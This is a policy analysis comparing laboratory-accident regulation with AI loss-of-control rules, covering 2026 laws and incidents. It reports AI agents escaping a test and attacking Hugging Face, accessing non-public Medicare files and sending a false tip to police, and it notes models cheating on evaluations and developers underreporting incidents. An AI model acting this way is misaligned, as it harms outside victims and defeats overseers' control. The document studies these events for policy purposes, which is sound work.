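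These cases contradict the claim that governments generally prefer fighting enemies to preventing accidents. Britain and Canada regulate laboratory accidents more broadly than theft. The United States lets chemical plants operate without federal security standards but still requires them to prepare for leaks, and it regulates private reactors very strictly to prevent accidents.

A government is likely to neglect accidents relative to attacks when it sponsors the work, oversees the work itself and has not yet faced an accident too large or too public to ignore. Secrecy makes the third condition more likely to hold. The American nuclear weapons program met all three conditions for decades, as did Soviet reactors and the Sverdlovsk laboratory. American pathogen research met them less fully between 2001 and 2014, when its accidents were small and got little attention.

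The narrower claim also predicts what happened once accidents became hard to ignore. The government paused some gain-of-function research within months of the CDC's public accidents in 2014 and banned part of it in July 2026, after a pandemic that many officials blamed on a laboratory. The other conditions had not changed, since the research was still federally funded and the agencies still oversaw it.

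The American navy is the best counterexample. A single office has both built and policed its hundreds of reactors, mostly in secret and without NRC licenses. The navy reports no reactor accident since its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for three decades, insisted on strict standards from the beginning rather than waiting for a disaster. His crews slept a few yards from the reactor, and one serious leak could have closed foreign and American ports to his ships. The danger fell first on the people who ran the program, unlike at Sverdlovsk, where it fell on families living downwind.

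The three conditions therefore make neglect more likely but not certain. The size of the effect is unknown because the cases are few, most come from the United States, and accidents that a state hides well mostly go uncounted. Secret programs with good safety records may also be missing from the evidence, since people rarely write books about them.

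## How far a laboratory accident resembles misaligned AI

Governments were most likely to neglect accidents when they sponsored the work, oversaw it themselves and had not yet faced an accident they couldn't ignore. Whether this applies to AI depends on how closely misaligned AI resembles a laboratory accident. One important difference is that a misaligned AI system, unlike a pathogen, has aims and may act against the people who try to correct it.

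| | Laboratory accident | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A microbe without aims, usually after a human error | A system pursuing aims that nobody intended |
| Containment | Airtight rooms, filters, protective suits | Isolated test environments, limited permissions |
| Early warning | A known exposure, a sick worker | Activity logs and tests, which the system may be able to influence |
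| Who does the research | Universities, government laboratories, some companies | At the frontier, mostly companies |
| Who pays | Largely governments | Mostly investors and customers |
| Who can inspect | Federal inspectors, for select agents | Often only the people the developer lets in |
| Reversing a release | Possible while the outbreak is small | Possible while the developer controls every copy |

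### Harm and containment

A virus escapes a laboratory through an accident, such as a torn glove or a mislabeled tube. It can evolve resistance to a drug, but this happens without planning and takes many infections. A misaligned AI system could study the particular safeguards around it and look for a way past them. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the evaluation group Palisade Research, saw something like this in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. He said the models understood that OpenAI did not want this, "but they did it anyway", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). However, OpenAI had told the models to hunt for software vulnerabilities and had removed their usual restrictions, so they may have taken an assigned task too far rather than pursued an aim of their own.

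An invented example shows why this matters for containment. Suppose a facility has ten possible ways out, each with a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw. If a virus has only a 1 in 100 chance of reaching any given flaw, it will escape about 0.1 percent of the time. An AI system that tries every route will escape whenever there is at least one flaw, which is almost 10 percent of the time, or nearly a hundred times as often. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reports that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the July attack failed, but the few that worked were enough for the attack to succeed.

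*What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) contrasts the strict regulations for experiments on dangerous viruses with the absence of rules to stop AI agents from escaping. This makes biology sound safer than it is, since an American company can engineer an unlisted hantavirus with its own money under very few rules. The contrast in physical containment is more convincing. OpenAI's test environment was not completely cut off from the internet, because the models needed to install software, and they got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that companies might have to send engineers to a data center to plug directly into its network instead of running such tests through the cloud. That would bring containment closer to that of a level 4 laboratory, but working this way would be about as inconvenient.

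### Early warning and reversal

Laboratory workers usually notice a needlestick at once, and a pathogen cannot deliberately hide the symptoms of an infection. The dangerous cases are the ones nobody notices, as when the CDC shipped samples that staff wrongly believed were dead. AI developers can record what a system does in far more detail than anyone can track a virus. But someone has to read the records in time, and tests are useful only if the system behaves the same way outside them. According to Gold, every frontier model recently tested by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to cheat at least some of the time.

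The first warning may also come from the victim. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The apparent crime was a test that had gone wrong at another company. The opposite mistake occurred in Oregon in 1984, when health officials attributed a deliberate poisoning to careless food handling.

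A release becomes harder to reverse the further it goes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, describes three grades. A "deviation" causes harm that people can easily contain, "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. A promptly treated needlestick would be a deviation, and the Beijing SARS outbreak, which stopped at nine cases, would be roughly a bounded loss. Even a pandemic usually falls short of a strict loss because survivors gain immunity and the disease becomes less deadly, but a similar recovery from a hostile AI system is not guaranteed.

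But AI may be easier to stop than a virus in the early stages. A developer that controls every copy of a model can shut it down in minutes, while nobody can switch off a virus in an infected worker. That advantage disappears once copies are running on other people's computers. IBTimes UK points out that an AI agent needs only an open connection to spread, whereas a pathogen needs a host, a border and time.

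One form of loss of control has no equivalent in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Nothing escapes and no system resists, so there is no release to detect or reverse, and safety rules modeled on containment would not prevent this danger.

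### Research, money and inspection

American laboratory oversight relies mainly on grant conditions, which give the government much less leverage over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A government could attach safety conditions when it buys AI, but a company with enough other customers could turn down the contract.

The preference claim can still apply to privately funded AI, because officials may favor their country's companies, hoping these will beat foreign rivals. Civil nuclear power was also a favored private industry, and it went 20 years without an independent regulator.

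Inspection would be harder for AI than for pathogens. Select agent inspectors overwhelmingly have relevant advanced degrees, according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, and they can check freezers, locks and paperwork. An AI inspector would need access to the developer's models and computers, and a government would have to compete with much higher private salaries to hire one. Surprise visits would also help less with AI. A survey of about 2,250 violations at select agent laboratories found that unannounced inspections revealed more high-risk violations than scheduled ones did. But an AI company that knows what a test contains can train its model to pass it, even if the inspector's visit is a surprise. The two researchers therefore recommend keeping tests secret from developers and changing them often.

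### What this does to the preference claim

A misaligned AI system is most like a hostile insider at a laboratory, who may use the access the institution granted against the institution's wishes. The American system offers little guidance here, because insiders are one of its weak points. The FBI can at least search a person's records, but a new AI system has no past to search, so its developer has to rely on tests.

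If the preference claim is right, officials would act quickly on such a system if they saw it as an enemy, but slowly if they saw it as a mishap in research they favor. These predictions conflict because the claim combines two motives, alarm at anything that seems to intend harm and reluctance to burden favored research. In biology, the two motives rarely favor different responses. Foreign terrorists cause alarm, and measures against them mostly leave domestic research alone, while a laboratory leak involves no enemy and preventing one does burden research.

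Misaligned AI may alarm governments because it looks hostile, but they may be reluctant to regulate it because the rules would fall on companies they want to succeed. If they place firm duties on those companies, alarm was probably the stronger motive, and if they only strengthen the defenses of possible victims, reluctance probably was. They could also be strictest about work in rival countries, as the July 2026 research policy was, and so respond to the danger with little burden on their own companies.

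*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for most components of loss of control, although it argues that the uncertainty still justifies sustained study. An official who accepts this has an honest reason to spend more on AI misuse, where the evidence may be stronger. Unequal spending therefore proves little in AI, as in biology.

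### Manheim's objection

David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* makes three contrasts:

- **What is exposed.** Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defenses. AI could also harm computer systems, infrastructure, economies and governments, few of which anyone designed to withstand such an attack.
- **What people can do about it.** Pandemics have well-studied countermeasures, laboratories have had decades to reduce accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Remedies for AI risk were almost entirely theoretical in 2024, when only a few thousand people worked on them.
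- **Standards.** Laboratories have established safety rules, and health agencies know who should report a disease and to whom. In AI it was unclear what anyone should report, and many researchers opposed safeguards.

Some of this was overstated or is now out of date. Manheim puts global health funding at "tens of trillions of dollars" a year, but the world spends only about $10 trillion on health in total. His account of biological standards fits laboratories in the select agent program better than the many American laboratories outside it. California and the European Union have also since adopted rules that explicitly mention loss of control. But he makes a good point about motives. Laboratory workers accept precautions partly because they would be the first to fall ill. Admiral Rickover's reactor crews, whose safety record was excellent, were similarly exposed to the dangers of their own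 work. An AI researcher is in no more danger from a misaligned model than anyone else, and so has less personal reason to be careful.

One commenter objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim answered that those hosts have evolved defenses too. Another doubted that any immunologist would call immunology well understood, since nobody can reliably predict whether a new vaccine will trigger an autoimmune reaction. Manheim replied that scientists at least have an accepted, if expensive, way to find out, through laboratory tests and then trials. He thinks AI has no equivalent, because developers can't verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment reveals little about later misuse.

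A commenter named Steve made the more basic objection that an analogy can be judged only by how well it supports a particular point, since two people may have similar hearts and different tastes in films. Manheim conceded that "often unhelpful" might have been a better title. He accepted some specific comparisons, for example that countries may pursue AI as they pursued biological weapons, without appreciating the danger of losing control of it, but still rejected the general claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. Someone else defended the comparison as the quickest way to explain AI risk to a beginner, but Manheim thought beginners learn the wrong things from such shortcuts.

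Steve is right about the logic, and his test helps show which of Manheim's contrasts matter here. The wider range of targets is a serious problem for anyone designing safeguards, but it is little evidence of whether governments neglect research they favor. The lack of proven remedies matters more, because officials have a defensible reason to delay when nobody knows what to require. Researchers' resistance to safeguards would make neglect more likely in AI than in biology. So Manheim's argument weakens the case for copying laboratory rules much more than the case for expecting similar politics.

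### Lessons from the select agent program

In 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published Anderson-Samways and Acharya's study of the Federal Select Agent Program as a possible model for AI regulation. Most licensing systems apply when a company sells or widely uses a product, but this program applies at the research stage. Between 2014 and 2021 it refused eight of the 20 proposals that met its definition of a restricted experiment.

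A license for AI development could work similarly, and the July attack strengthens the case for one because one of the models involved had not yet been released. But unlike a plague sample, which is already dangerous when it arrives, an AI model becomes dangerous during training, if it ever does. A regulator would therefore have to decide in advance which projects need a license. Gain-of-function research is a closer parallel than the storage of a known pathogen, because the research itself may create the hazard.

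The program's fixed list misses new pathogens, and a list for AI could go out of date even sooner. Judging each project by its risk instead would require predicting that risk. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that regulators would not be able to predict how dangerous an organism is from its genetic sequence reliably enough for decades, and perhaps not for a century. A method that could do this might also help people design dangerous organisms. The committee suggested flagging suspicious sequences for closer attention instead.

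Anderson-Samways and Acharya propose an AI version of these flags, which might mark models of unprecedented size or with unusual training data. They would combine checklists for known dangers with case-by-case assessment, and slow or pause development where nobody can assess the risk. Canada already uses both checklists and case-by-case assessment for pathogens, and the agents on its special security list account for only 0.2 percent of the laboratory work it regulates. Officials may still prefer a checklist. A former CDC official told the researchers that the agency fears liability if its inspectors misjudge a risk, whereas with a checklist it can blame the laboratory for not following the rules.

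The American policy of July 2026 only partly changes this lesson. It shows that the United States can move beyond a list of pathogens, as Cobb notes. But it works through federal funding, while the Select Agent Program, which binds everyone, still uses its list. The policy also requires scientists to predict what their experiments might produce, which the 2010 committee found so difficult, and nobody yet knows how well they will do it.

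The seven outcomes are also a fixed list, though a more flexible one. Most came from work on bioterrorism but suit accidents reasonably well too. An AI list written for misuse would apply less well to misaligned systems. Skill at hacking makes a model more dangerous both in an attacker's hands and when the model is misaligned. But an attacker has no particular use for a model that resists correction, so a list of abilities that attackers want could easily omit that trait.

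### Accidents that AI helps people cause

GovAI, an AI policy research center, argues that work on AI and biology has focused largely on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. It gives three reasons. Accidents are a persistent problem in both legitimate laboratories and weapons programs. AI makes advanced biology easier, so more people may attempt it. Some will be "grey zone" actors, GovAI's term for hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories that work outside normal safety procedures but mean no harm.

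The second and third reasons could reinforce each other. If AI doubled the number of laboratories doing a dangerous kind of work, and each new one had three times as many accidents as each old one, the total would quadruple. These figures are invented, and GovAI says only that AI "may" raise the overall risk. AI might also make experienced laboratories safer, for example by spotting mistakes in their procedures.

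GovAI's four priorities are:

1. Require biosafety certification from users who want access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities.
2. Set up a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
3. Have insurers, funders and investors check biosafety standards.
4. Write containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

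Certification could cover laboratories that grant conditions miss. An American company that studies a hantavirus without federal money might still want to use an advanced AI model, and would have to prove that its laboratory was safe to get access. It could avoid the requirement by using a model that anyone can download and run, so the measure depends on developers keeping control of the best models.

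GovAI's argument is about biological accidents, not misaligned AI. Typically, the AI system does what its user asks, and the user then accidentally spills the resulting material. Better laboratory training would help prevent such accidents but would not correct a model's aims. The two problems overlap in automated laboratories, where a misaligned system could run experiments itself, and a rule that stops the equipment would help in either case. Even so, neglect of biological accidents in AI policy is not evidence that governments also neglect misaligned AI.

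### Four predictions for AI

If governments treat misaligned AI as the United States has treated laboratory accidents, four things should follow.

1. **Institutions for misuse will come first.** Governments will set up offices, tests and budgets for AI-assisted weapons and hacking before comparable ones for loss of control. The early signs are mixed. The American center for AI standards focuses mainly on weapons and cybersecurity, while South Korea's safety institute also covers loss of control, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Britain's rules on laboratory accidents came before its rules on theft, so a bad AI accident before a bad attack could reverse the order.

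2. **Duties to prevent accidents will stay voluntary or depend on government money.** Laboratories have an advisory manual and a set of grant conditions. AI companies rely less on grants, so their equivalents would be published promises and the terms of government contracts. A law that required every frontier developer to guard against loss of control, with penalties whether or not it sold to the government, would contradict this prediction.

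3. **Binding rules will follow a visible incident, and politicians will justify them by security.** The select agent law followed the anthrax letters, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect that strict rules on AI development will also have to wait for a "warning shot". Many people used the same phrase about the July attack, according to Booth. Laws that passed before July 2026 would count against the first half of this prediction if they already covered loss of control. Laws that legislators defended mainly as protection against developers' own mistakes would count against the second half.

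4. **The rules will leave some developers uncovered.** American laboratory rules miss companies that work on unlisted pathogens without federal money. In AI the gap is likely to be somewhere else, because funding matters less. A rule that applies only above a certain size would miss smaller developers, even if they later built equally dangerous systems. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss the models it tests or uses internally, including the unreleased one in the July attack.

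## What governments have done about AI misuse and loss of control

### Offices and mandates

Governments started work on AI misuse and loss of control at the same time. Had they followed the laboratory precedent, they would have set up institutions for misuse before comparable ones for loss of control. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His order gave three examples of the danger: a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out major cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A few days later Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, whose first priorities included both loss of control and abilities that attackers could use.

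The American and British governments both shifted their focus toward misuse in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. In February, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the American institute, also founded in 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to look for back doors in adversaries' AI systems. The department did not mention loss of control in its announcement.

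The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a similar emphasis. It addresses misuse with tests and conditions on funding, but treats loss of control mainly as a research topic. The plan calls for tests of whether models could help with weapons or hacking, for tighter controls on chip exports, and for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their customers. It also calls for a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on how models work inside and how people can keep control of them.

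Britain's institute kept working on loss of control after its name changed. In April 2025, two months after the change, it published tests of whether AI systems could copy themselves onto other computers. That July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It has also kept testing whether frontier models cheat. However, it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

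The prediction about institutions was wrong about timing, though American priorities since 2025 fit it. The stronger evidence of misuse gave officials a defensible reason for those priorities in 2025, but the incidents of 2026 weakened that reason. In October 2026, a new White House task force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). A study doesn't require the center to do anything differently, and the center's instructions would have to change before the American emphasis did.

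### Binding duties on developers

Under US federal policy, duties to prevent AI accidents have so far been voluntary or dependent on government money, as predicted. Contrary to the prediction, the European Union and California have made such duties mandatory regardless of funding.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whether or not they sell to governments. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply and names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers can decline to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide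 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon;
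- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Of the three risks, only help with weapons is clearly misuse, since the other two can happen without anyone intending harm. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

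SB 53 is weaker than it sounds because each company writes its own plan, and a vague plan is easier to comply with than a demanding one. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Illinois has since adopted a law that, unlike SB 53, requires audits.

| Measure | How it treats loss of control | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
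|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | One of four named risks | Act binding; code voluntary | Commission can enforce |
| California's SB 53 | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Binding | In force |
| White House accord | Controls against hacking and unintended access | None | Signed by six companies |
| Australia's planned standards | Reports of misaligned behavior under consideration | Binding if enacted | Bill due in 2027 |
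| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Power to order a shutdown | Binding if enacted | In committee |

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page AI Responsibility Accord on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists commitments to internal controls, a team to check that they work, and outside scrutiny. The controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking or "gaining unintended access to technical systems". The companies therefore promised to prevent accidents as well as misuse, but the government can't penalize them under the accord for breaking that promise.

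Voluntary commitments may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that they can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. A court might use them to judge whether a developer was careless. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can also act against a company that misleads the public about its safety practices.

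The federal government has no binding rules on AI accidents, and it has also left developers' main duties on misuse voluntary. This reflects a reluctance to burden companies rather than greater concern about enemies than about accidents. Crowell & Moring describe a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks. Executive Order 14409 includes national security measures but rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Even the July 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research mostly exempts computational work.

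The federal government has been much firmer with people who might misuse AI and with China, a rival state, than with American developers, whom it has left mostly free. Using AI to break into a computer is already a crime, and a 2025 law bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. Since 2022, export controls have also restricted sales of advanced chips to China. This difference in treatment fits the part of the preference claim about research that a state favors.

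Congress could still weaken the state laws that count against the prediction. A draft Senate bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers, such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep laws that protect the public better than the federal law.

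### The incidents of 2026

Nobody is known to have died in the AI incidents of 2026, but they had victims outside the companies responsible. The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, involved about 700 OpenAI agents and lasted about two and a half days. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC News. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that for several days OpenAI's staff did not know what was happening.

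In June another OpenAI agent, assigned to collect public health data, opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The files held general data rather than patients' personal details. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government in mid-September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He also confirmed that agents had reached data on at least five Australian government websites. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

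Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into other organizations' systems. It told the Australian hearing that it had found no cases involving the country's government sites. In October its models tried to get into American government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

These events are the AI equivalent of minor laboratory accidents, because people could contain the harm. They also show the limits of relying on companies to report on themselves. SGGP reports that OpenAI admitted to California's investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had made 27 of those cases public. Some of the unpublished cases may have been trivial, but if the figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew of.

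### What the incidents changed

The European code and California's SB 53 both covered loss of control before the July attack, which disproved another prediction, that binding rules would come only after a visible incident. SB 53 is the more surprising of the two because California is home to many of the leading AI companies, and no accident on that scale had yet forced its legislature to act.

Where no such rules existed, the incidents did prompt action, most clearly in Australia. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September. It promised a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties and have models independently tested, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government acted quickly even though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects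 minor. But Australia has few frontier developers to protect, so its decision is weak evidence of how a government treats research it favors.

Australia's promises are also less definite than the headlines suggest. The review recommended that the government "consider" requiring reports of misaligned behavior within a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, reports in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

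American officials have mostly used existing laws. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In mid-October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A source quoted in *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express) said the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the attack can't have caused the investigation, though it may have sped it up.

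California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, as Khaleej Times reports in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. The state is suing under its law on unfair business practices, and wants money and a court order against the practices it considers unlawful (Sostav, *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*). If Bonta wins, the court could impose a duty to test models safely, which legislators haven't done. But OpenAI disputes the allegations, and a case like this can take years.

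Congress had passed no law on loss of control by early December, about 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. After the anthrax letters, it took eight months to pass the select agent registration law. To match that pace, it would have to act by about late March 2027. But the letters killed people and the July attack did not, so a slower response would not by itself show that Congress puts fighting enemies ahead of preventing loss of control.

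A new Congress meets in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so any law needs either some Republican votes or the signature of Trump, who has promised only to "encourage" AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for a mandatory framework for frontier developers but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

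The White House task force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

Under the same prediction, politicians would also justify new rules on security grounds. That doesn't describe the EU or California well. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law that also protects fundamental rights, and SB 53's supporters presented it largely as a transparency and public safety measure. Bonta's case is about a developer's carelessness. The reasons are more mixed in Australia and the US federal government, partly because the accidents looked like attacks.

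### When an accident looks like an attack

To a victim, an AI agent that breaks in by mistake looks much like one that a criminal sent, so the most natural response is to call people whose job is to catch attackers, as Hugging Face did in July.

Australia followed this route. OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for cybersecurity tips, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister's department then reviewed the "AI-driven cyber incident" with the national cybersecurity coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The Australian AI Safety Institute also took part. In the United States, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House task force, although one of his three deputies is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

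Security agencies have staff on call, experience in tracing intruders and contacts in other countries, which a new AI regulator would need years to build. But they usually investigate who caused an incident and what that person wanted. In a loss of control, the important questions are why the system did something nobody asked for and why its developer failed to notice.

Criminal law has a similar problem because many hacking offenses require intent. OpenAI had apparently broken no existing law in the Medicare case, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A person who opened the same files on purpose might well have faced charges. The law is stricter with an adversary than with a careless developer, even when the damage is the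 same. This only weakly supports the preference claim, because criminal law treats intent this way in nearly every field.

Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offense, under which a company that developed a harmful model would be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm to happen. Australia adopted a similar offense for foreign bribery in 2024. Reasonable steps are harder to define for AI because experts disagree about which safeguards work, and a company might use that disagreement as its defense.

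FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson prefers not to speak of AI systems as if they were people. He argues that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This puts responsibility on the company, as a safety regulator would. But his example assumes that the tool followed its instructions. OpenAI told its models to look for software vulnerabilities in a test, not to attack Hugging Face. A rule about faulty instructions would miss failures that follow from reasonable instructions.

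Confusing an accident with an attack would be most dangerous between rival states. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the Chinese account of the summit mentions both preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The agreement has no means of enforcement or verification. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would even define an "incident".

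The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, who wrote that if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline would let Washington explain quickly, but Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and a real attacker would also claim it was an accident. Logs that outsiders could check would make the claim more credible, but both governments might refuse to share them because the logs could reveal how their best models work.

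The confusion also makes it harder to test the preference claim. If Australia gave its signals directorate more money to watch for rogue agents, the money would appear in the budget as defense against attack, even though it also protected the country from a friendly company's mistakes. Duties on developers are easier to interpret because they put the cost of protection on the company, whereas Kwon's advice that Australian organizations strengthen their websites would leave that cost with the public.

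### Who and what the rules miss

As predicted, AI rules leave some developers uncovered in every jurisdiction that has them. SB 53 applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it requires a full safety plan only from those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

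Thresholds of this kind save small companies from paperwork, but they miss more dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach today, and the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year (both figures are invented). A developer could reach the same ability below California's threshold after one year and below the European one after three. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, which could keep the threshold useful if legislators act on the advice.

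SB 53 addresses models that a company uses only internally better than predicted. A large developer's plan must cover the risk that such a model gets around its overseers, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments. The European Act mainly covers models offered on the European market, although companies that sign the code also promise to assess risks during development.

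A larger gap is in which events companies must report. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack hurt nobody physically, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it, even though SB 53 covers the company. A laboratory working with a select agent, by contrast, must report an accident as small as a needlestick.

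The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap, more obviously. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu on the need to prevent "catastrophic harm". Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and developers that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

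But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July attack that prompted the bill began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as written might well not apply to it. The testing exclusion is useful because developers need to provoke bad behavior in tests without reporting every success. A better rule would exempt whatever stays inside the test and cover anything that gets out, as the select agent rules do.

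Anthropic's draft of a federal law would close part of the gap in coverage. Under the policy framework behind it, the rules would cover a developer of very large models once its annual AI revenue passed $500 million or its annual spending on AI research passed $1 billion. A company with an unreleased model and no customers could qualify. However, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge of a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has come near those figures. A regulator with only that power could not have blocked the models involved in the 2026 incidents unless it could show a near-term risk of far greater harm.
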